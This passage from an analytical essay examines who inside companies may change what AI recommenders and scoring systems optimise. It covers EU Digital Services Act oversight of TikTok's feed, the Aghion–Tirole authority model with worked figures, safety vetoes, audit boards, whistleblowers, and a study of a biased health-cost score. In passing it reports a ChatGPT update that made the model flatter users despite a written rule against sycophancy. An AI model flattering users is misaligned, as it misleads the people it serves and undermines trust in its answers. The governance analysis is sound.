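These findings are preliminary. TikTok may examine the Commission's files and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms its view, it can order TikTok to comply and fine it up to 6 percent of worldwide annual revenue. According to Stokel-Walker, TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for as much as $186 billion in revenue in 2025. The maximum fine on that amount would be about $11 billion, nearly twelve times what Meta owes in New Mexico. Martin's November report mentions no final decision on the February findings and no commitment by TikTok to change its feed in response.

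The Commission has some advantages over Biedscheid. The First Amendment and Section 230 do not bind it, and it can apply the same duties to TikTok's large competitors, although it has challenged TikTok's recommender first. But it is no faster. New Mexico's case took 32 months from complaint to judgment, and the Commission took slightly longer from opening its investigation to issuing a preliminary finding on the "For You" feed.

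In September the Commission also proposed a law, the KIDS Act, that would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when recommending content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this rule. Read literally, "solely" would allow a feed that took 99 percent of its score from predicted viewing time and 1 percent from stated interests, and that feed would rank most videos as before. An effective rule would have to set a minimum weight for other signals or require tests of the resulting feed.

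### Who may act inside the company

Article 41 of the Digital Services Act requires each very large platform to have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, with enough authority and resources and with access to the management body, the company's top decision-making group. The head of compliance must be an independent senior manager who reports directly to that body and may warn it about systemic risks or breaches of the Act. The company cannot remove this person without the management body's approval.

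Compliance officers must also ensure that the company identifies the risks covered by Article 34 and takes effective measures against them. Article 41 gives them only a power to warn, and the Act gives them no right to block a launch, restore an earlier version of a recommender, or choose a new objective. The management body remains responsible for running the company, must approve its policies on systemic risk at least once a year, and must take an active part in decisions about managing those risks.

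A protected warning can still matter because a head of compliance can take it directly to the directors. In Facebook's disputes over MSI, the integrity team had to get its proposals past people who were judged by the metric it was criticizing. Directors who have received a warning also have a reason to act on it, since they cannot easily claim ignorance if the Commission later asks for the company's records.

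The warning is less useful where one owner controls the management body, because it may go to the person who chose the metric. Compliance staff may also see no reason to warn anyone about the feed if they receive only the kind of figures in TikTok's report, such as counts of removed videos.

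## Ways to divide the authority inside an organization

Under Article 41 of the Digital Services Act, a platform's head of compliance can warn its directors about the feed but cannot change it. Executives often have the right to change the feed but know little about what it does to users. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. In the paper's theory, real authority depends on information. A superior can always reverse a subordinate's decision, but usually won't if the subordinate knows much more and the two want roughly the same thing.

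Companies publish little about who may change an objective, so arguments for any way of dividing that authority rest mostly on theory, published proposals and disputes like those at Facebook and OpenAI. There is better evidence about organizations that buy their systems, because researchers have compared one vendor's score with the health records of the patients it ranked.

### When the formal right changes little

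Aghion and Tirole's model has a principal, here an executive, and an agent, here a product team. Many possible changes look alike until someone studies them, and some would do harm. If the executive keeps the formal right to decide, the executive's expected benefit is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·αB

- B is the benefit to the executive of the change the executive would like best.
- E is the probability that the executive learns enough to identify that change.
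- e is the probability that the team learns enough to identify the change it would like best.
- α is the fraction of B that the executive gets, on average, from the team's favorite change.

The first term covers cases where the executive knows the options and picks one. The second covers cases where only the team knows them, so the executive approves the team's proposal. If neither knows the options, nothing changes and the benefit is zero. Aghion and Tirole also subtract the cost of the executive's own investigation.

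Suppose B is 100, E is 0.2, e is 0.8 and α is 0.6. The expected benefit is 20 + 0.8 × 0.8 × 60 = 58.4. In 100 decisions, the executive chooses independently 20 times, approves the team's proposal 64 times and does nothing 16 times. About three quarters of the changes that go ahead are therefore ones the executive approved but could not judge.

In a simple version of the model, α is also the probability that both sides prefer the same change. The formal right then affects the outcome only when both sides know the options and disagree, which happens in 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.4 = 6.4 percent of decisions. If the executive gave the team an irrevocable right to decide, the executive's expected benefit would fall only from 58.4 to 52. It might not fall at all, because a team that nobody can overrule has more reason to study its options. If e rose above 0.96 and E stayed the same, the executive would gain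 by giving up the right.

Suppose the company judges the team by watch time, and proxy drift makes watch time a worse guide to what the executive wants, lowering α from 0.6 to 0.3. The expected benefit drops to 39.2, but the executive still approves 64 proposals in 100, because in the model even a poorly matched proposal is better than none. An executive who knew that α had fallen would have more reason to investigate, but a dashboard built on watch time would not reveal the change.

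Aghion and Tirole acknowledge that real authority is hard to measure. Counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates would miss proposals that subordinates weaken or drop on their own, as Facebook's "bad for the world" team did. The model also leaves out users. B is the executive's benefit, so an executive with full information may still choose something that harms users.

### The product owner decides within guardrails

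Most commonly, the person responsible for a product may change what it optimizes as long as no guardrail metric worsens past its limit. This owner gets evidence of drift, such as a survey in which users say they regret the time they spent, from the team's own researchers or from another team whose guardrail the change has breached. The owner has the final say in any disagreement unless a guardrail fails, in which case the affected teams negotiate, as they do at Airbnb.

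This arrangement can make the team more willing to share what it knows, as well as encouraging it to study its options. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate gains from sharing information that would make the superior's investigation easier only if β is greater than e, where β is the fraction of the subordinate's benefit that survives, on average, when the superior's preferred change prevails. If β is 0.6 and e is 0.8, the team does better to keep quiet. A team with the formal right to decide doesn't have this reason to keep quiet, and a well-informed executive may suggest something useful when the team has found nothing. A product owner may therefore discuss signs of drift more openly if the team can't lose its project as a result.

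The company usually judges the owner by the goal metric, which may be the number that has drifted. Performance pay can make this worse. Aghion and Tirole find that better measurement of a subordinate's performance increases the subordinate's real authority, partly because the superior then checks less. They cite an account of General Electric in the 1980s, when the corporate office ran its mature businesses through budgets and bonuses and gave its attention to newer ones such as medical equipment. This is sensible while the measure is sound, but if it has drifted, the team has a financial reason not to notice and executives are checking its work less.

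Defenders of the arrangement have a good argument for letting the owner tune the weights, since teams change them constantly, most changes are small and easy to reverse, and no superior could study them all. The argument doesn't extend to choosing the goal metric or the guardrails, because an owner who controlled both could design a test that every change they favored would pass.

### A safety function can halt but not redefine

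A company can instead give a safety team the right to block a launch or order a rollback. The team gathers its own evidence from tests, complaints and expert reviewers, so it can learn of drift without relying on the people responsible for the metric. The safety team has the final say on whether a change goes ahead. The product team decides what to propose next, and the existing objective stays in place if nobody proposes a change.

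*Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (Schuett, 2022) applies a model from corporate risk management to AI companies. Product teams are the first line and manage risks from day to day. Risk and compliance specialists are the second line, and they advise and challenge the first. Internal auditors are the third, and they check the work of both and report to the board. The model clarifies who should raise a problem, but a company still has to decide whether the second line can block a decision it challenges. For example, OpenAI's Model Behavior team challenged the April 2025 update that made ChatGPT flatter users, but could not stop it.

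The National Institute of Standards and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary US government guide, recommends that organizations assign responsibility for superseding, disengaging or deactivating AI systems whose performance or outcomes are inconsistent with their intended use. A feed whose metric has drifted fits this description only if the company has stated the feed's intended use in terms other than that metric. If the company has written that the feed exists to increase watch time, a feed that increases watch time is working as intended. The guide leaves organizations to choose who gets this responsibility and who picks the objective of any replacement system.

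NIST is revising the framework. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The recommendation about assigning responsibility doesn't depend on those references, but removing them would leave companies with less official guidance on some of the harms that integrity teams look for.

A veto can give a safety team more influence than its knowledge would suggest. Aghion and Tirole show, in one variant of their model, that a superior who cannot tell good projects from harmful ones can still refuse to approve anything until the subordinate provides evidence that rules out the harmful ones. This works if the evidence is "hard," meaning the superior can verify it. A safety team could check the results of a test for flattery, for example, but not a product manager's assurance that users are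 happy. OpenAI's testers were at a disadvantage because their impressions were not hard evidence.

The power to halt is weaker after launch because a rollback has drawbacks. Aghion and Tirole describe "contingent delegation," in which a subordinate may start a project without approval and the superior can stop it later at some loss. The superior intervenes only if letting the project continue would lose more than stopping it. Suppose a rollback would sacrifice unrelated improvements worth 30, while the loss from drift grows by 5 each quarter. The rollback would become worthwhile only in the seventh quarter. OpenAI faced a similar choice when it decided how far back to roll ChatGPT's model.

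Product teams complain that reviewers with a veto block too much, because reviewers get blamed for the harm they let through but seldom get credit for a useful launch. The teams may then tell the reviewers less, for the same reason as in the model. A company could limit both problems by making each halt temporary. For example, a safety team could stop a launch for two weeks, after which the launch would go ahead unless an executive extended the halt. The safety team could still act quickly, and the final decision would belong to someone responsible for both the benefits and the harm. This would not help if the executive always sided with the product team, but the company would at least have a record of who released the system and when.

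### An executive ratifies against written criteria

An executive who decides disputes case by case will hear about each one late, when a launch date is approaching and two teams have already committed to their positions. The company can instead set the criteria in advance. It might decide, for example, that if the share of surveyed users who call their time well spent falls by three percentage points over two quarters while watch time rises, the ranking team has 60 days to propose a new objective. The executive still has the final say, but must either adopt the proposal or give written reasons, based on the criteria, for keeping the old objective. No junior employee has to persuade a superior that the metric has failed, because the survey result starts the process.

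Good criteria reduce how much an executive must learn. Checking a survey against a threshold takes far less time than studying every possible set of weights. If this raised E from 0.2 to 0.5 in the earlier example, the expected benefit would rise from 58.4 to 74. Aghion and Tirole predict that closer supervision will lead a team to put less effort into finding improvements, because its superior is more likely to overrule it. But the executive would be worse off only if e fell from 0.8 to below 0.28, leaving aside the effort of the extra supervision.

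Writing the criteria early also helps when decisions are urgent. In Aghion and Tirole's analysis, a superior investigates less when the product will soon be obsolete, and approves without checking if the subordinate's interests are close enough to the superior's own. They suggest that a subordinate might therefore submit a proposal late if the superior would dislike it, and that late proposals deserve extra scrutiny. AI companies release models in quick succession and watch each other's rankings, so their executives often decide under this kind of time pressure.

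But criteria are proxies too, and people write them with the last failure in mind. Zuckerberg set a clear condition for Facebook's fixes, but it relied on meaningful social interactions (MSI), the metric in dispute. In April 2025, OpenAI had a written rule against sycophancy but no launch test for it.

These failures suggest that a company should not use a disputed metric to judge that metric's replacement, and that it should make sure someone actually measures each criterion. The executive also needs some freedom to depart from the criteria, because nobody can foresee every case. If the executive has to record the reasons each time, a board can see whether the departures always favor growth.

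The number of decisions matters as much as the criteria. A superior with too many subordinates loses real authority to them, and Aghion and Tirole argue that some overload can be worthwhile because it leaves subordinates room for initiative. That initiative isn't worth the lost authority when the decision is what a whole product should optimize. Aghion and Tirole also describe how a superior can avoid this loss by building a reputation for overruling only proposals that would do real damage. An executive who ignored routine weight changes would have more time for the one or two proposals a year that affect the goal metric.

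### A board or committee independent of the product decides

An organization can also give the decision to people with no stake in the product's metrics, such as the company's directors, a committee of senior staff from other departments, or outside experts. They can receive evidence of drift directly from auditors or employees, and the product team must follow their decision. In principle, this is the strongest protection against a team that defends its own metric.

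Board members usually know the least about the product. Aghion and Tirole use boards as an example of lost authority. Shareholders have limited control over directors, top executives may dominate the directors, and the executives often approve whatever the divisions send them. A bigger board does not necessarily know more. If each of five members has a 4 percent chance of learning enough to judge a proposal independently, the chance that at least one does is about 18 percent, which is lower than the single executive's 20 percent in the earlier example. Members who want the same outcome have a reason to let one another do the studying. Members with conflicting aims may study harder, but they may also veto more, and a product team can sometimes play them against each other.

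Internal auditors could give a board its own source of information. Schuett argues for them in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023). They answer to the board instead of senior management and assess whether the company's controls work. To assess the controls on a system's objective, they would need extensive access. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020) notes that internal financial auditors typically have unrestricted access to the information, people and records they need, and that the head of internal audit decides how much evidence a conclusion requires. For a recommender, equivalent access would cover the weights in production, the results of past experiments and the proposals that teams abandoned.

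Few auditors understand ranking models or reward signals. To address this, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes "co-sourcing", in which the company's own auditors keep control of the plan, methods and board reporting, and outside specialists join them on particular audits. The specialists add technical skill and make the results more credible. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends a specialized audit team for a government project to build artificial general intelligence, and suggests an inspector general for the project as one option. US agencies already have inspectors general, and the Government Accountability Office also audits those agencies from outside.

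Critics of external auditing worry that an organization's legitimacy depends more on being seen to undergo an audit than on what the audit examines, and Schuett thinks the same could be true of internal audits. For example, auditors could certify that a company followed its launch procedure for every change without checking whether watch time still measured what it was supposed to. Auditors can give the board evidence, but the board has to choose the new objective, because auditors who chose it would later have to audit their own decision.

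A board can exercise this authority well only if it limits itself to a few decisions. Aghion and Tirole observe that companies tend to centralize decisions that affect other divisions or the firm's future and to delegate those that affect mainly one division. Under this approach, a recommender's product owner could adjust the weights, while an executive or board would set the goal metric and the guardrail limits, which affect other teams and people outside the company. Large cumulative changes in the weights would also need approval. A board that is independent of the product team may still depend on the company's owner, as SpaceX's board depends on Musk.

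### Protection for staff who escalate

Automatic triggers detect only what a company already measures, so every arrangement also relies on employees to report other problems. The employee who first sees the problem is often junior to the person whose success depends on the metric. Reporting it may help users and the company, but the employee bears the risk.

Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that OpenAI dismissed the three in October 2026 for what it called a breach of trust in handling sensitive information. The researchers, whose dispute with the company was not about a metric, accused it of putting corporate interests before safety. One of them said OpenAI had objected to how he communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.

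An employee who notices drift needs a way to report it without going through the manager responsible for the metric. Schuett suggests that internal auditors could serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. The company should also have to respond by a fixed date, since it could otherwise ignore the report until after the launch. Attaching the objection to the launch record, in the employee's own words, would prevent doubt about what decision-makers were told. It is still unclear, for example, what OpenAI's decision-makers heard from their testers in April 2025. Companies that use outside evaluators should agree beforehand on what staff may tell them.

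Protection against dismissal is harder to design. Article 41 requires the management body's approval before a company removes its head of compliance. A company could extend this rule to anyone with an unresolved report, so that the manager under criticism could not dismiss the critic alone. A manager could still dismiss a poor performer who filed a report to keep a job, but someone outside the reporting chain would first have to check the reason.

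Whistleblower laws may not help much with a drifted metric. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks or violations of the act. An analyst who thinks a feed wastes teenagers' evenings would rarely qualify, and so would depend mostly on the company's own rules.

### When an organization buys its system

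A hospital that buys a system can set up any of these arrangements and still be unable to change the objective, because the vendor chose it. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, studied a commercial score that health systems used to select patients for extra help, including dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The health systems wanted to help the patients with the greatest health needs, but the score predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

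The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. The score did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But Black patients cost an average of $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, and the researchers point to barriers to care and reduced trust in doctors as likely reasons. At the 97th percentile of the score, where the program automatically selected patients, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. Cost had probably misrepresented need from the start, so the problem was a poor proxy more than drift. Like drift, it went unnoticed because the score performed well by its own measure.

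Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models the same way but with different targets. The table describes the patients each model ranked in the top 3 percent.

| What the model predicted | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
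| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the target from cost to illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients. It also had a price for anyone trying to control spending, because the selected patients accounted for less of it. (The study's best-known figures, a rise from 17.7 to 46.5 percent, come from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients with sicker Black patients until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. They show the size of the disparity, not the effect of a new target.)

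The hospital had formal authority over who entered the program, and doctors reviewed patients who scored above the 55th percentile. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled. They would have made up 18.3 percent if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, and 26.9 percent if it had chosen the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level. The doctors could depart from the score but corrected little of its bias, so much of the real authority lay with the company that had chosen what the score predicted.

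The researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated their analysis on 3,695,943 patients nationwide and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two sides then tried a new target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, keeping the sample, input data and training process the same. The excess fell 84 percent, to 7,758. This was a trial, and the researchers hoped to include the improvements in a later version. The correction depended on unpaid outsiders and on a manufacturer that chose to cooperate.

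New York's financial and health regulators wrote to the vendor's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, on the day the study appeared. They told it to show that the product, Impact Pro, was not discriminatory or stop using it, as Government Technology reported. The company answered that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost." That was true, but the complaint was that the model should not have been predicting cost. The regulators objected in their letter, quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, that the score relied on historic spending and so favored White patients who had had better access to care.

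Some buyers looked for a fix that didn't depend on the vendor. Sendhil Mullainathan, a co-author of the study, wrote in *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (The New York Times) that the researchers had offered health systems free help to build a new score and that there were "many takers." Other vendors began to check their products. Milliman (2020) applied the study's definition of bias to two of its models for Medicare patients and reported no sign of it, though a vendor's test of its own product is weaker evidence than a test by a customer or researcher.

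Article 25 of the EU AI Act has since set out who is responsible when a buyer changes a system. A buyer takes on the legal duties of a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. A hospital could meet the last condition by using a budgeting model to decide who receives care. The original vendor must then give the buyer the information and technical access it needs, unless the vendor had clearly ruled out turning its system into a high-risk one. The EU is phasing in its rules for high-risk systems.

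Article 25 does little about a bad target. If a vendor sells a score for finding patients in need, retraining it to predict illness instead of cost leaves its purpose unchanged. The retraining might still count as a substantial modification, so a hospital that fixed a high-risk score could take on the vendor's duties, which it would avoid by continuing to use the flawed version. If a proxy drifts without anyone altering the system, Article 25 shifts no responsibility. Article 26 is more useful in that case because it requires organizations that use high-risk systems to monitor them, and to inform the vendor and suspend use if they have reason to think the system endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The vendor usually keeps the power to redefine the target, even when the buyer has to suspend use.

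A buyer can gain more control through a contract that requires the vendor to disclose what the system predicts, give notice before changing the target, and keep the previous version available for a time. A small clinic may be unable to negotiate such terms, but it can compare the scores with its own patients' records, which is how the researchers found the disparity.
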